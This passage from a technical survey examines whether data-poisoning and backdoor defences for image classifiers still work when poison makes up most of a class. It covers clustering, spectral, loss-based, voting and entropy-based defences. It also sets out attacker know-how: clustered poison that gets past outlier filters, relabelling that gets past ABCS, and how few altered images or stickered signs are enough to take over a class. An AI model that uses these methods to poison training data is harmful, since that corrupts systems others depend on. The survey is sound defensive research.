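### Choosing from the list with trusted samples

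A defender can use a few samples that are certainly clean to choose between the candidates. In Charikar and colleagues' semi-verified model, the defender has n samples, of which an unknown αn are genuine and the rest arbitrary, plus k verified samples from the clean distribution. The number of verified samples needed to choose among m candidates grows only with log(m).

One verified picture may be enough to pick the right one of the three groups of dogs. In the example above, a single picture is typically 55 standard deviations from its group's average, but that distance is spread over 3,072 directions. Along the line between two candidates, the picture is only about one standard deviation from its group's average, so if the candidates are ten standard deviations apart, it is almost always closer to the right one. When two candidates are close together, the choice is less certain, but a mistake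 also matters less.

The two models are closely related. A defender without verified samples could draw random groups of k samples from the untrusted data and treat each group as if it had been verified. Each group is entirely clean with probability of about α^k, so roughly (1/α)^k groups should include a clean one. For α = 0.3 and k = 2, that is about 11 groups. The untrusted data can replace the verified samples, but the list becomes longer and the defender won't know which entry is right.

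*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extends these guarantees to classification. It studies threshold functions, which classify samples by which side of a boundary they fall on, with labels supplied by crowd workers. It proves that learning an accurate classifier is still possible when most of the workers are malicious, provided the others make random mistakes at a limited rate.

### Longer lists and smaller errors

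For years, every known algorithm returned a list whose best entry was still fairly inaccurate. When the clean data follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in every direction, the best algorithms returned about 1/α candidates with an error of order √log(1/α). Researchers had also proved that no algorithm can do better unless its list grows faster than any fixed power of 1/α. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked how much longer the list has to be to make the error as small as the defender wants. For an error of δ, they found that a list of

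L = exp( O( log²(1/α) / δ² ) )

candidates is enough, and that no algorithm can manage with a substantially shorter one. The length doesn't depend on how many numbers describe each sample, which nobody had known before.

The formula omits a constant, but setting it to 1 illustrates the trade-off between the error and the number of candidates. With α = 0.3, an error of 1 takes about 4 candidates, an error of 0.5 about 330, and an error of 0.25 about 12 billion. Choosing among L candidates takes of order log(L) / δ² verified samples, where δ is the error. For an error of 0.5 that is about 23, whereas averaging verified samples of CIFAR-10 size alone would take about 12,000 to reach the same error.

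The algorithm isn't practical, though. It needs more than exp(L) untrusted samples, which for a list of 330 is a number with over 140 digits. Chen and colleagues describe the running time as polynomial, which it is in the number of dimensions, but the formula's other terms make it far too long even at moderate accuracy. The result matters here mainly because it shows that, in principle, a defender can estimate the clean average as precisely as they like when 70% of the data is poisoned, as long as they have a few trusted samples and the clean data follows a known pattern.

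### Damage well below one half

The swap argument proves that a defender with no outside knowledge can't be safe when half of a class is poisoned. Smaller fractions aren't necessarily safe either, and many defences fail when much less of the class is poisoned.

One reason is that images and texts consist of thousands of numbers. Bahng and Zhang consider a defender who discards every sample that is unusually far from the average. In d dimensions, ordinary samples are about √d standard deviations from the centre, so the defender has to keep samples at that distance. An attacker can place all the poison at that distance in the same direction. No poisoned sample is then further out than a clean one, but if a fraction ε of the samples is poisoned, together they shift the average by ε√d. With 10% poison and 3,072 dimensions, the shift is about 5.5 standard deviations. A filter that checks for directions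 in which the samples vary too much would catch this, and its error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how an attacker can exploit outlier removal. The task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using 13,007 images from the MNIST collection. The defence computed the centre of each class and discarded images that were too far from their class's centre, either in total or along the line between the two centres. It then trained a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker added poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data, so they made up about 23% of the full training set. Even if they had all had the same label, they would have been less than 40% of that class.

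When the defender knew the true class centres, none of the attacks tested raised the test error above 4%, and Steinhardt and colleagues calculated that no attack could raise it above about 7%. When the defender computed the centres from the poisoned data, as a real defender must, the error rose from 1% to 40%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The poison had moved the centres and turned the line between them, so the filter accepted points far outside the original data. On photographs of dogs and fish, the error similarly rose from 1% to 22%. Both datasets were still safe with 5% poison or less.

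The defence learned what a normal image looks like from data that the attacker had already altered. So did the selection method that reconstructed a typical dog from a poisoned model, and all 100 dog images it then selected were poisoned.

Far less poison is enough for text. On IMDB film reviews, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error from 12% to 23% with 3% poison, even though this defender knew the true centres. The reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gives the attacker many ways to hide the poison.

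In *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) then designed attacks that evade five kinds of outlier removal. Besides the two filters based on class centres, they tested filters that discard samples with a high loss, samples far from their nearest neighbours, and samples that don't fit the main patterns of variation in the data. With 3% poison, the error of a spam filter rose from 3% to 24%, and the error on the film reviews from 12% to 29%.

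The attacks evade filters by coordinating the poisoned points. A filter that looks for isolated points will keep a poisoned point if several others are right next to it, so the attacker puts the poison in tight clusters. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common linear classifiers and a fixed filter, two distinct poisoned points, one per class and repeated as often as necessary, can do as much damage as any attack with more distinct points. To get past a filter based on loss, the attacker first picks a bad model that still fits the training data well, then chooses poison that fits this model and steers training towards it. The poisoned samples end up with a low loss, so the filter keeps them.

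These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's procedure, and they only had to ruin a linear classifier's accuracy. Outlier removal also has to catch nearly all the poison, whereas Meta-Sift can discard any doubtful example, which helps to explain why it still returned clean base sets when 40% of a class was poisoned. But that result covers only twelve attacks, and the swap argument gives no reason to expect the same result against other attacks.

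### When the poison isn't a perfect imitation

The swap argument assumes that the poison would pass for a clean class. In the BadNets example, the defender would have to consider it possible that the true "dog" class is assorted vehicles and animals with a red square on them. The argument treats this as being as likely as the truth because it assumes the defender has no outside knowledge. A defender who assumes that one kind of object rarely belongs to two classes could reject this possibility, because the trucks labelled "dog" look like thousands of pictures labelled "truck".

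Meta-Sift's results on half-poisoned classes fit this. It did better than chance against all twelve attacks, but could only have guessed against a perfect imitation. The mathematics rules out only a guarantee that covers every attack, so a better algorithm could still do well against those twelve at 50% poison, or even at 60%.

However, a perfect imitation is easy to make in at least one case. Suppose an attacker swaps the labels of half the dogs and half the cats in CIFAR-10. Both classes now contain 2,500 dogs and 2,500 cats, which is just what the same attack would produce if "dog" meant cat and "cat" meant dog. Comparing the classes doesn't show which labels are correct, because both have the same mixture of pictures. The attacker has changed 5,000 labels, or 10% of the dataset, and a classifier trained on the result can do no better than chance at choosing between the two labels.

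This attack destroys accuracy on two classes but does not plant a backdoor. For a backdoor, the poisoned pictures need a trigger that most clean ones lack, and a defender can look for that trigger if they are willing to make assumptions about what triggers are like.

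## Which other defences depend on a clean majority, and which do not?

A defence that sorts a training set has to separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones and then decide which group is poisoned. More poison often makes the first step easier, because a large group of samples with the same trigger stands out more than a small one. The second step tends to fail once clean samples lose their majority. Whether a defence can work when more than half the samples are poisoned therefore depends mostly on what it uses to identify the poisoned group: the groups' sizes, a fixed share of the data, a vote between models, or the speed at which a model learns each group.

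### Counting the samples in each group

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, presented an early defence that needs no trusted data. It examines a model's activations, the numbers that its internal nodes produce for a given input. A model trained on the BadNets example answers "dog" both to real dogs and to trucks with red squares, but the activations behind the two answers differ. The defence works as follows:

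1. Train a model on the untrusted data.
2. For each label, collect the activations of the last hidden layer for every sample with that label, and compress them to ten numbers per sample.
3. Divide these samples into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns each sample to the nearer one.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, the first three steps separated poisoned from clean samples with 99.97% accuracy. Results were nearly identical at 15% and 33%, the highest rate Chen and colleagues tested. But k-means always returns two clusters, even for a class with no poisoned samples, so the outcome depends on the last step.

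The fastest rule for that step compares cluster sizes. If an attacker can poison at most p% of a class, any cluster containing less than p% of the class is suspect. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, but some split 70 to 30, so size alone can't distinguish a class with 35% poison from a clean one. Another rule measures how well two clusters fit the data and, if they fit well, discards the smaller, "assuming that the adversary cannot poison more than half of the data". If only 45% of the dog class is clean, this rule discards the real dog images and keeps the red-square images.

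Chen and colleagues got their best results from exclusionary reclassification, a rule that doesn't depend on cluster size. The defender trains a new model without one cluster, then uses it to classify that cluster's samples. Let l be the number classified under their given label, and p the number assigned to the most common other class. If l/p is below 1, the cluster is probably poison. Poisoned trucks with red squares, for example, are classified as trucks because the new model still trains on the truck class. In the experiments, l/p was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean classes.

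This test may not show which cluster is poisoned. Suppose the defender sets aside the real dogs instead. The only "dogs" left in training are objects with red squares, so the new model will probably call many of the real dogs cats, and they will score as poison too. Because both clusters can score as poison, the defender knows that the class contains two kinds of picture, but not which to keep. Chen and colleagues give scores only for poisoned clusters within poisoned classes, so they didn't test this case. Starting with the smaller cluster would avoid the problem, but that again assumes a clean majority.

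Chen and colleagues suggest letting a person identify the poisoned cluster by looking at an average image of each cluster, or at its most common words. In a set of film reviews, one cluster of 479 reviews had the attacker's trigger, the invented signature "travelerthehorse", among its main words. This check works at any poison fraction, although subtle triggers would be much harder to spot.

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, use a different kind of grouping with an explicit limit on the attacker. In a dataset of n samples, the attacker may poison at most n/2 − 1. The method rests on the idea that training on poisoned data doesn't help a model with clean data, and vice versa. To measure this, they define the self-expansion error of a set S in the presence of another set T:

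ε(S | T; α) = E[ error on S of a model trained on S′ ]

where S′ is a random sample containing a share α of each class in S and T combined. Without T, the error is written ε(S; α). It is low if a random part of S is enough to learn the rest. T is incompatible with S if

ε(S; α) ≤ ε(S | T; α)

which means that mixing T into the training data brings no improvement on S.

Their Theorem 2.3 concerns a dataset made of two groups, A and B, where no part of either group helps with any part of the other. Among all subsets with the lowest possible self-expansion error, the smallest lies entirely in A or entirely in B. A mixed subset can't be the smallest, because it could drop its members from one group without its error rising. The theorem treats A and B alike, so if one group is poisoned, the subset could consist entirely of poisoned examples.

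Finding that subset exactly would take far too many training runs. Instead, the program trains on a sample, keeps the images with the lowest loss, and repeats this with a smaller set each time. It then removes the resulting subset from the data and starts again on the rest, until it has divided all the data into subsets.

A vote then decides which subsets are clean. The program trains one model on each subset, and each model votes for every subset where its predictions match more than half of the labels. Each vote is weighted by the number of samples the model was trained on. The program keeps a subset if its weighted votes total more than n/2, where n is the total number of samples. Models trained on clean subsets vote for the clean subsets, so these always pass as long as more than half of the data is clean.

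Consider 1,000 samples of which 450 are clean, and suppose that the clustering worked perfectly and that the poisoned subsets support one another too:

| Subset | Votes from clean subsets | Votes from poisoned subsets | Total (more than 500 needed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 clean | 450 | 0 | 450 | removed |
| 200 clean | 450 | 0 | 450 | removed |
| 300 poisoned | 0 | 550 | 550 | kept |
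| 250 poisoned | 0 | 550 | 550 | kept |

The defence returns all of the poison and none of the clean data. With exactly 500 of each, no subset would pass, so the program would reject everything, which would at least warn the defender. It would also reject everything with 55% poison if the two poisoned subsets came from unrelated attacks and didn't vote for each other.

Here n counts the whole dataset, so clean images of trucks and horses count in this vote, whereas Meta-Sift compares dogs only with other dogs. If 3,000 of the 5,000 dog images in CIFAR-10 were poisoned, clean images would still have 94% of the votes. In principle, incompatibility clustering could still work against this attack, if its clustering step still produced pure subsets.

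Jin and colleagues didn't test enough poison to show whether their defence needs a clean majority. They ran 165 attack scenarios on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, poisoning 5%, 10% or 20% of the source class. The defence reduced attack success to below 1% in 134 of them, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from about 93% to 91%. It stopped 50 of 55 attacks at 5% poison, 48 at 10% and only 36 at 20%. On 24 standard dirty-label attacks, it succeeded 22 times, while none of three older defences, including activation clustering, succeeded more than five times.

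That decline is surprising because, in a separate measurement, poison and clean data became more incompatible as Jin and colleagues raised the amount of poison in a class to equal the amount of clean data. Greater incompatibility should make the two easier to separate. The approximate search may explain the decline at 20%, since it can return mixed subsets that the theorem rules out.

### Removing or keeping a fixed share

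Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examine activations class by class, but they rank the samples instead of grouping them. They compute the average activations of the class, R̄, and find the direction v in which the activations vary most. Each sample x, with activations R(x), then gets the score

score(x) = ( (R(x) − R̄) · v )²

The defender chooses an upper bound ε on the poisoned share, removes the highest-scoring 1.5ε of the class, and retrains the model.

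The scores depend on where the class average lies. Suppose the centres of the clean and the poisoned images are 10 units apart along v. The average lies on the line between them, closer to the larger group:

| Poison in the class | Distance from average to clean centre | Distance from average to poisoned centre | Typical clean score | Typical poisoned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 1 | 81 |
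| 40% | 4 | 6 | 16 | 36 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | 36 | 16 |

When more than half of a class is poisoned, the clean images become the outliers. Suppose 60% of a 5,000-image class is poisoned, and ignore the spread within each group. A defender who expects 10% poison removes 750 images (1.5 times the expected number), all of them clean. A defender who knows the true fraction does worse, removing 90% of the class, including all 2,000 clean images, and keeping 500 poisoned ones. If two thirds or more of the class were poisoned, that defender would delete all of it.

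Below one half, more poison helps this defence as well. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups, for ε below 1/2, if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the μ are the two centres and σ² bounds the variance within each group. The right-hand side shrinks as ε grows, so a larger group of poisoned images doesn't have to lie as far away. Their main tests on CIFAR-10 agree with this. After they added 250 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, one round of removal left as many as 57 behind. After they added 500, it left at most seven, although 23 remained in one further test with a different type of network.

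DBD, from *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), relies on the labels of a fixed share of the data. It first trains most of the model without labels for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), so the model can't learn to link a trigger to the label "dog". It then trains the final layer with labels for ten epochs and splits the whole dataset in half by loss. Finally, it trains on the low-loss half with labels and on the other half without them.

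If 60% of the dataset is poisoned, even a perfect ranking leaves at least a fifth of the trusted half poisoned. But if the poison is concentrated in one class, that badly poisoned class could end up entirely in the untrusted half, because the split covers all classes at once.

Zhao and Wressnegger's comparison of DBD with their own coreset method provides some evidence on this point, although they don't discuss it in these terms. They poisoned 5% of the data in both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 training images each. In CIFAR-10, that is 2,500 images, or a third of the enlarged target class. In Tiny-ImageNet, it is 5,000 images, all labelled as a class with at most 500 clean images, so about 91% of the target class was poisoned.

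DBD cut the success rate of BadNets to 2.2% on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet BadNets succeeded 98.9% of the time, and the six other attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time. Results on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, suggest that the loss of a clean majority doesn't fully explain this difference. Poisoning 5% of GTSRB takes about 2,000 images, while an average class has about 900. DBD still kept the success rates of three of the seven dirty-label attacks below 1%, though three others succeeded at least 80% of the time. The type of trigger evidently matters at least as much as the poison's share of the class.

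### Voting between models trained on different data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k separate parts, trains a model on each, and classifies each test image by a vote among the models. It doesn't try to find the poisoned samples. A hash function assigns each sample to a part using only that sample's content and label, so adding one sample can't move any other sample to a different part.

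This makes it possible to prove how much poison a prediction can withstand. One inserted or deleted sample affects one part, and so changes at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up and narrows the gap between them by two. Apart from ties, the prediction stays the same as long as the number of insertions and deletions is at most

⌊ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2 ⌋

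Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, 151 for "dog" and 60 for "truck". The gap is 91, so inserting 45 samples can't change the answer, whatever they contain. Replacing a sample counts as one deletion and one insertion. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided the trigger wouldn't already fool models trained on clean data.

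The certificate is therefore a number of samples, which doesn't depend on half of a class being clean, and it is very small. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, or about 0.02% of the training set. The majority that DPA needs is a majority of models, and the proof has to allow for a single bad sample ruining a model. With the training set split into 250 parts, one per model, 126 well-placed samples could in theory control every prediction.

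*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each sample to train several models, in a planned way. According to Jin and colleagues, the improved method certified 16% of CIFAR-10 test images against 50 poisoned samples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean samples to predict correctly, a training set of N can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If that is true, voting schemes are within a constant factor of the best possible result.

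When an attack exceeds the certified limit, voting can work well or badly, and it does not protect a class that is mostly poisoned. Suppose a clean-label attack poisons 3,000 of the 5,000 dogs in CIFAR-10, and the defender divides the dataset into 250 parts. Each part has about 20 dogs, and the hash function spreads the poison among the parts roughly evenly. Poisoned dogs will outnumber clean ones in about three quarters of the parts. If each model follows the majority in its part, the attacker will win about three quarters of the votes, a larger share than the 60% of dogs that were poisoned.

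### Discarding what the model learns first

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) treats the images that a classifier learns first as poison, whereas Meta-Sift keeps them. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained models on CIFAR-10 under nine backdoor attacks, each poisoning 10% of the data. In every case, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and for six of the attacks the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

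Both rules can work because Meta-Sift crops and blurs the images, which damages many triggers, while ABL leaves them unaltered. ABL can identify the poisoned examples only if the model learns the backdoor quickly.

More poison strengthens this signal, whereas it eventually reverses the result of methods that rely on size. If 5,000 images contain the trigger, the model trains on it ten times as often in each epoch as it would with 500, so it learns the trigger sooner. Li and colleagues confirmed that the loss on poisoned images falls faster as the poisoning rate rises.

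ABL starts by widening the gap. For an image with loss ℓ, it trains on

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5

Above 0.5 this is ordinary training, and below 0.5 it pushes the loss back up. Clean images hover around the threshold, while the poisoned ones fall so quickly that they get through it. After about 20 epochs, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. It then trains on

average loss on the other 99% − average loss on the isolated 1%

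so that the model learns the bulk of the data while unlearning the isolated images. Most of the poison may still be in that 99%. But because every poisoned image relies on the same link between trigger and class, unlearning the link on 500 images weakens it for all of them.

Li and colleagues report that isolating 1% of the training set is enough even when half of the set is poisoned. If all the poisoned images have the same label, as in a BadNets attack on a single class, the target class contains 25,000 poisoned images and at most 5,000 clean ones. At least 83% of the class is then poisoned, far above the level at which Meta-Sift failed.

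ABL reduces the model's accuracy, however, and it doesn't produce a clean subset that another defence could use. In Zhao and Wressnegger's comparison, average accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was 40.8% with ABL, against 61.4% without a defence. ABL also unlearns 1% of the data even when none of it is poisoned, which reduced accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to 83.4%.

#### Harvey

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, do try to remove all the poison, with a method called Harvey. They found that it is easier to collect poisoned images by their low loss than to collect clean ones by their high loss. Harvey therefore trains a model to be as strongly backdoored as possible and uses it as a detector:

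1. Train an ordinary model for 20 epochs and put the half of the dataset with the lowest loss in a suspect group.
2. Train a new model on the suspects while making it unlearn the other half. Then divide the data again with this model, and continue with the most suspicious half of the new suspects. The division settles down after about ten rounds.
3. Rescue clean images of the target class. By now the model answers "dog" so readily that most real dogs are suspects too, so an earlier version of the model, from the first round, picks them out.
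4. Train the final model on everything that isn't a suspect.

The loss in these steps is C · (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the image's label and C is a constant. The threshold in the second step is C/2, so an image becomes a suspect when the backdoored model gives its label a probability above one half.

Harvey first splits the data in half, much as DBD does, but the size of the suspect group then depends on the model. If more than half of the whole dataset were poisoned, some poison would start in the wrong half and the model would begin by unlearning it. Later rounds might or might not correct this.

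Harvey has worked even when far more than half of a single class was poisoned. In their main tests, Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 10% of the data. This put 5,000 poisoned images alongside at most 5,000 clean ones in the target class of CIFAR-10, and 10,000 alongside 500 in that of Tiny-ImageNet, where 95% of the class was therefore poisoned. They report that attack success stayed below 2% even in the worst case.

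One setting used a clean-label attack to poison every image of a Tiny-ImageNet class, leaving no clean images of that class to recover. This setting is also weak evidence for Harvey, because the researchers left the attack out as ineffective when they returned to the dataset a year later.

#### Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection

Their later method, Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection (ABCS), keeps roughly 55% of CIFAR-10. A coreset is a small subset that can stand in for the full dataset, and one common way to build it is to pick the samples that a model classifies with the least confidence. This tends to leave out poisoned images, because a model quickly learns to classify them with high confidence.

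ABCS measures uncertainty by entropy. If the model at epoch t gives image x the probability p_t(c | x) of belonging to class c, the entropy is

H_t(x) = − Σ p_t(c | x) · log p_t(c | x), summed over the classes c

With ten classes, a model that gives "dog" 99% and divides the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.08. If it hesitates equally between "dog" and "cat", the entropy is 0.69. Measured at one moment, entropy is unreliable, especially late in training, when the model has become sure of most clean images too. ABCS therefore averages it over T epochs:

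CENT(x) = (1/T) · Σ normalise( H_t(x) ), summed over the epochs t = 1 to T

where normalise(a) = (a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min), with the minimum and maximum taken over all images in that epoch. This cumulative entropy is high for images that stay uncertain for a long time.

ABCS first trains for ten epochs and uses the average entropy of the correctly classified images to decide how many images to keep. In each of the next 40 epochs, the model trains on the whole dataset, partly unlearns the most uncertain images so that they stay uncertain, and updates each image's score. The images with the highest scores become the coreset, and a new model trains on them from scratch.

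Zhao and Wressnegger tested ABCS on a clean-label attack that poisoned half of the target class in CIFAR-10. The coreset contained no poison, and the attack succeeded 0.88% of the time. Under the same type of attack and at the same fraction, Meta-Sift's selection from the target class had been about 23% poisoned. Attack success was also fairly low for the other defences in the comparison, at 0.45% for Harvey, 1.5% for ABL and 3.9% for DBD. These results suggest that methods that look for quickly learned triggers can still work when half of a class is poisoned, at least against this attack.

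On Tiny-ImageNet, ABCS held BadNets to 0.11% and five other attacks to 0.51% or less even with about 91% of the target class poisoned, and accuracy stayed close to that of an undefended model. Zhao and Wressnegger describe this only as a test with 5% of the dataset poisoned. They give the rarity of poisoned samples as one reason the method works, but those samples are rare only in the dataset as a whole, not in the class under attack.

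Still, these results show only that ABCS kept the poison out. They don't show whether it found the class's 500 clean images, which is harder. Losing all 500 would have lowered average accuracy over 200 classes by at most half a percentage point. That drop hardly matters to someone training a general classifier, but a defender who wants a base set with examples of every class needs to know whether ABCS kept those images.

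ABCS can avoid a poisoned class because, unlike Meta-Sift, it doesn't select the same number of images from every class. Zhao and Wressnegger chose this design to reduce the risk of selecting poisoned images from the target class. On CIFAR-10, the coresets still produced about the same accuracy in each class as the full clean dataset.

The researchers used a lower poisoning rate when all the poison came from a single source class. Their usual rate of 5% would have taken 2,500 images, half of a CIFAR-10 class, so they reduced it to 1%, or 500 images, explicitly to leave most of that class clean. Attack success then averaged below 5%. They did not test the harder case, in which half of the trucks are relabelled as dogs.

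### Triggers that a model learns slowly

This is consistent with the swap argument. ABL, Harvey and ABCS don't need a clean majority in the class because they assume instead that a model learns poison faster than clean data. The attacker can try to break that assumption, which may take less poison rather than more. ABCS let slightly more poison through at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 5%.

Some existing triggers often succeed against Harvey. Low Frequency, an attack that spreads a smooth, barely visible pattern over the image, succeeded 40% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 79% on Tiny-ImageNet. Adaptive Blend succeeded 75% of the time on CIFAR-10. Against ABCS, Low Frequency succeeded only 3.0% of the time on CIFAR-10.

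Zhao and Wressnegger also attacked ABCS by giving some of the poisoned images random labels, which keeps the model's predictions for them uncertain. With half of the poisoned images relabelled this way, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image succeeded 30% of the time despite ABCS, compared with 71% without a defence. Low Frequency reached 24% and BadNets 17%. Relabelling weakens the attack but gets it past the filter, and the backdoor is still usable.

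Poison without a trigger could be worse for ABCS. If someone relabels cats as dogs, a model's predictions on those images will probably stay uncertain for many epochs, and ABCS favours such images. A defender worried about false labels in general would do better with a method like Meta-Sift, as long as most of the class is clean.

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, found that models learn some backdoors more slowly than clean data and others faster. They also put up to seven attacks into one dataset, each aimed at a different class, poisoning a total of about 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of GTSRB. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and ABL all failed to stop several of the attacks, even though most of the data was clean. Spectral signatures did best on CIFAR-10, but three attacks still succeeded almost every time. Their own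 defence compares how each image's loss changes during training with the losses of 250 trusted images, so it needs the kind of data that clean-subset recovery is supposed to supply.

### Classes of very different sizes

CIFAR-10 has equal classes, whereas most real datasets don't. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, shrank nine of its ten classes and had the attacker relabel images from the small classes as the large one. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each defence found under a BadNets attack:

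| Defence | Large class twice the size of the others | Large class 100 times the size |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 55.6% | 29.7% |
| Activation clustering | 56.1% | 39.2% |
| ABL's isolation step | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| RPP | 96.7% | 100.0% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to the use of statistics about whole classes or the whole dataset, which the large class comes to dominate. This attack is the reverse of majority poisoning, since the poisoned images are mixed into a huge number of clean ones. A defender therefore can't fix a method based on size by making sure that clean samples vastly outnumber poisoned ones.

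RPP, their own method, scores each image separately. It adds random noise to the image and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change:

ΔP(x) = E[ max over classes of | p(x) − p(x + noise) | ]

A trigger tends to keep the prediction from changing, so poisoned images score low. No step in RPP compares the number of poisoned images with the number of clean ones. In a test on the balanced CIFAR-10 with a faint trigger and 10% poison, enough to make up about half of the target class, RPP found 99.7% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 15.9% of the clean ones.

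However, RPP sets the threshold for "low" using a calibration set of 100 clean images, so it relies on trusted data instead of a clean majority. Its theoretical guarantee gives a false alarm rate of about 6% for the settings used, but the actual rate ranged from 3% to 25% against ten attacks on the uneven versions of CIFAR-10. The proof assumes that the calibration images come from the same distribution as the clean images being inspected, which is hard to arrange when the dataset is uneven and of unknown origin.

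The table below compares the defences. The last column gives the largest poisoned share of a class in the experiments described here, calculated from the overall poisoning rate where necessary.

| Defence | What identifies the poison | When poison passes one half | Largest share of a class tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | smaller cluster in a class | keeps poison, removes clean data | 33% |
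| Incompatibility clustering | fewer votes, weighted by size | same, but only at half of the whole dataset | about 20% |
| Spectral signatures | distance from the class average | removes clean data first | about 9% by its designers |
| DBD | high-loss half of the dataset | trusted half must contain poison if most of the dataset is poisoned | 91%, failed |
| DPA | nothing, models vote | no guarantee, and none well below half | certificate covers nine CIFAR-10 images |
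| ABL | 1% learned fastest | signal gets stronger | at least 83%, worked |
| Harvey | high confidence of a backdoored model | still works in one class, uncertain for the whole dataset | 95%, worked |
| ABCS | low cumulative entropy | still works in one class, uncertain for the whole dataset | 91%, worked |
| RPP | stable prediction under noise | no built-in limit, but needs clean calibration images | about 50%, worked |

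## How many samples give an attacker the majority of one class?

An attacker has the majority of a class when poisoned samples with that label outnumber clean ones. The number needed depends on how the attacker gets the poisoned samples into the class, but on CIFAR-10, altering 2,501 of the 50,000 images can be enough.

### Counting the changes

Take a class with n clean samples. The attacker can relabel samples from other classes, usually after adding a trigger, or add new samples with the chosen label. Both methods leave the n clean samples in place, so with m poisoned samples the per-class poison fraction is

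m / (n + m), which is above 1/2 when m > n

A clean-label attack instead alters samples that are already in the class. The class still has n samples in total, and the fraction is

m / n, which is above 1/2 when m > n/2

Altering samples takes half as many changes because each one adds a poisoned sample and removes a clean one. An attacker can also remove clean samples by giving them some other label. Suppose the attacker alters a samples in place, brings in b from outside and relabels r clean ones as something else. The class then has a + b poisoned samples and n − a − r clean ones, so the poison has the majority when

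2a + b + r > n

Relabelling takes many more samples than altering when the poison fraction is far above one half. To poison a fraction f of a class that starts with n samples, an attacker must relabel f/(1 − f) · n samples from other classes or alter f · n of the class's own. For 90% of the dog class in CIFAR-10, that means relabelling all 45,000 training images of the other nine classes or altering 4,500 dog images.

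However, an attacker may not need to poison half of a class. Meta-Sift worked at 40% and failed at 50%, so on CIFAR-10 it could start to fail anywhere from just over 3,333 relabelled images to 5,000, or from just over 2,000 altered dog images to 2,500.

### The same counts as overall poisoning rates

If a dataset has K classes of equal size, it has Kn samples, and the thresholds become overall poisoning rates:

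- relabelled samples: 1/K
- added samples: 1/(K + 1) of the enlarged dataset
- samples altered in place: 1/(2K)

The more classes a dataset has, the smaller the share of it an attacker needs to poison to gain the majority of one class. The table gives the minimum number of poisoned images required, which is the same whether the attacker adds new images or relabels existing ones.

| Class | Clean images | Relabelled images needed | Share of dataset | Altered images needed | Share of dataset |
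|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any class | 5,000 | 5,001 | 10% | 2,501 | 5% |
| GTSRB, largest class | 2,250 | 2,251 | 5.7% | 1,126 | 2.9% |
| GTSRB, smallest class | 210 | 211 | 0.54% | 106 | 0.27% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, any class | 500 | 501 | 0.5% | 251 | 0.25% |
| ImageNet, average class | 1,281 | 1,282 | 0.1% | 641 | 0.05% |

The class sizes for GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, come from *A lightweight network architecture for traffic sign recognition*. They must refer to the training set of 39,209 images, because the smallest class has 210 images and every class in the full dataset has at least 270. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues explain in *Man vs. Computer* that they built the dataset from video recorded on German roads, keeping 30 frames of each physical sign and dropping every class with fewer than nine signs. About three quarters of the signs went into the training set,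 so a class of nine signs would have about seven there, which gives 210 images.

The 210 images of the smallest class therefore show only seven real signs. Someone who had put stickers on four of them before the camera car drove past would have poisoned 120 images, or 57% of the class, without editing any image files. When samples come in groups like this, an attacker may need to reach far fewer groups than samples.

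### What a poisoning rate of 10% can mean

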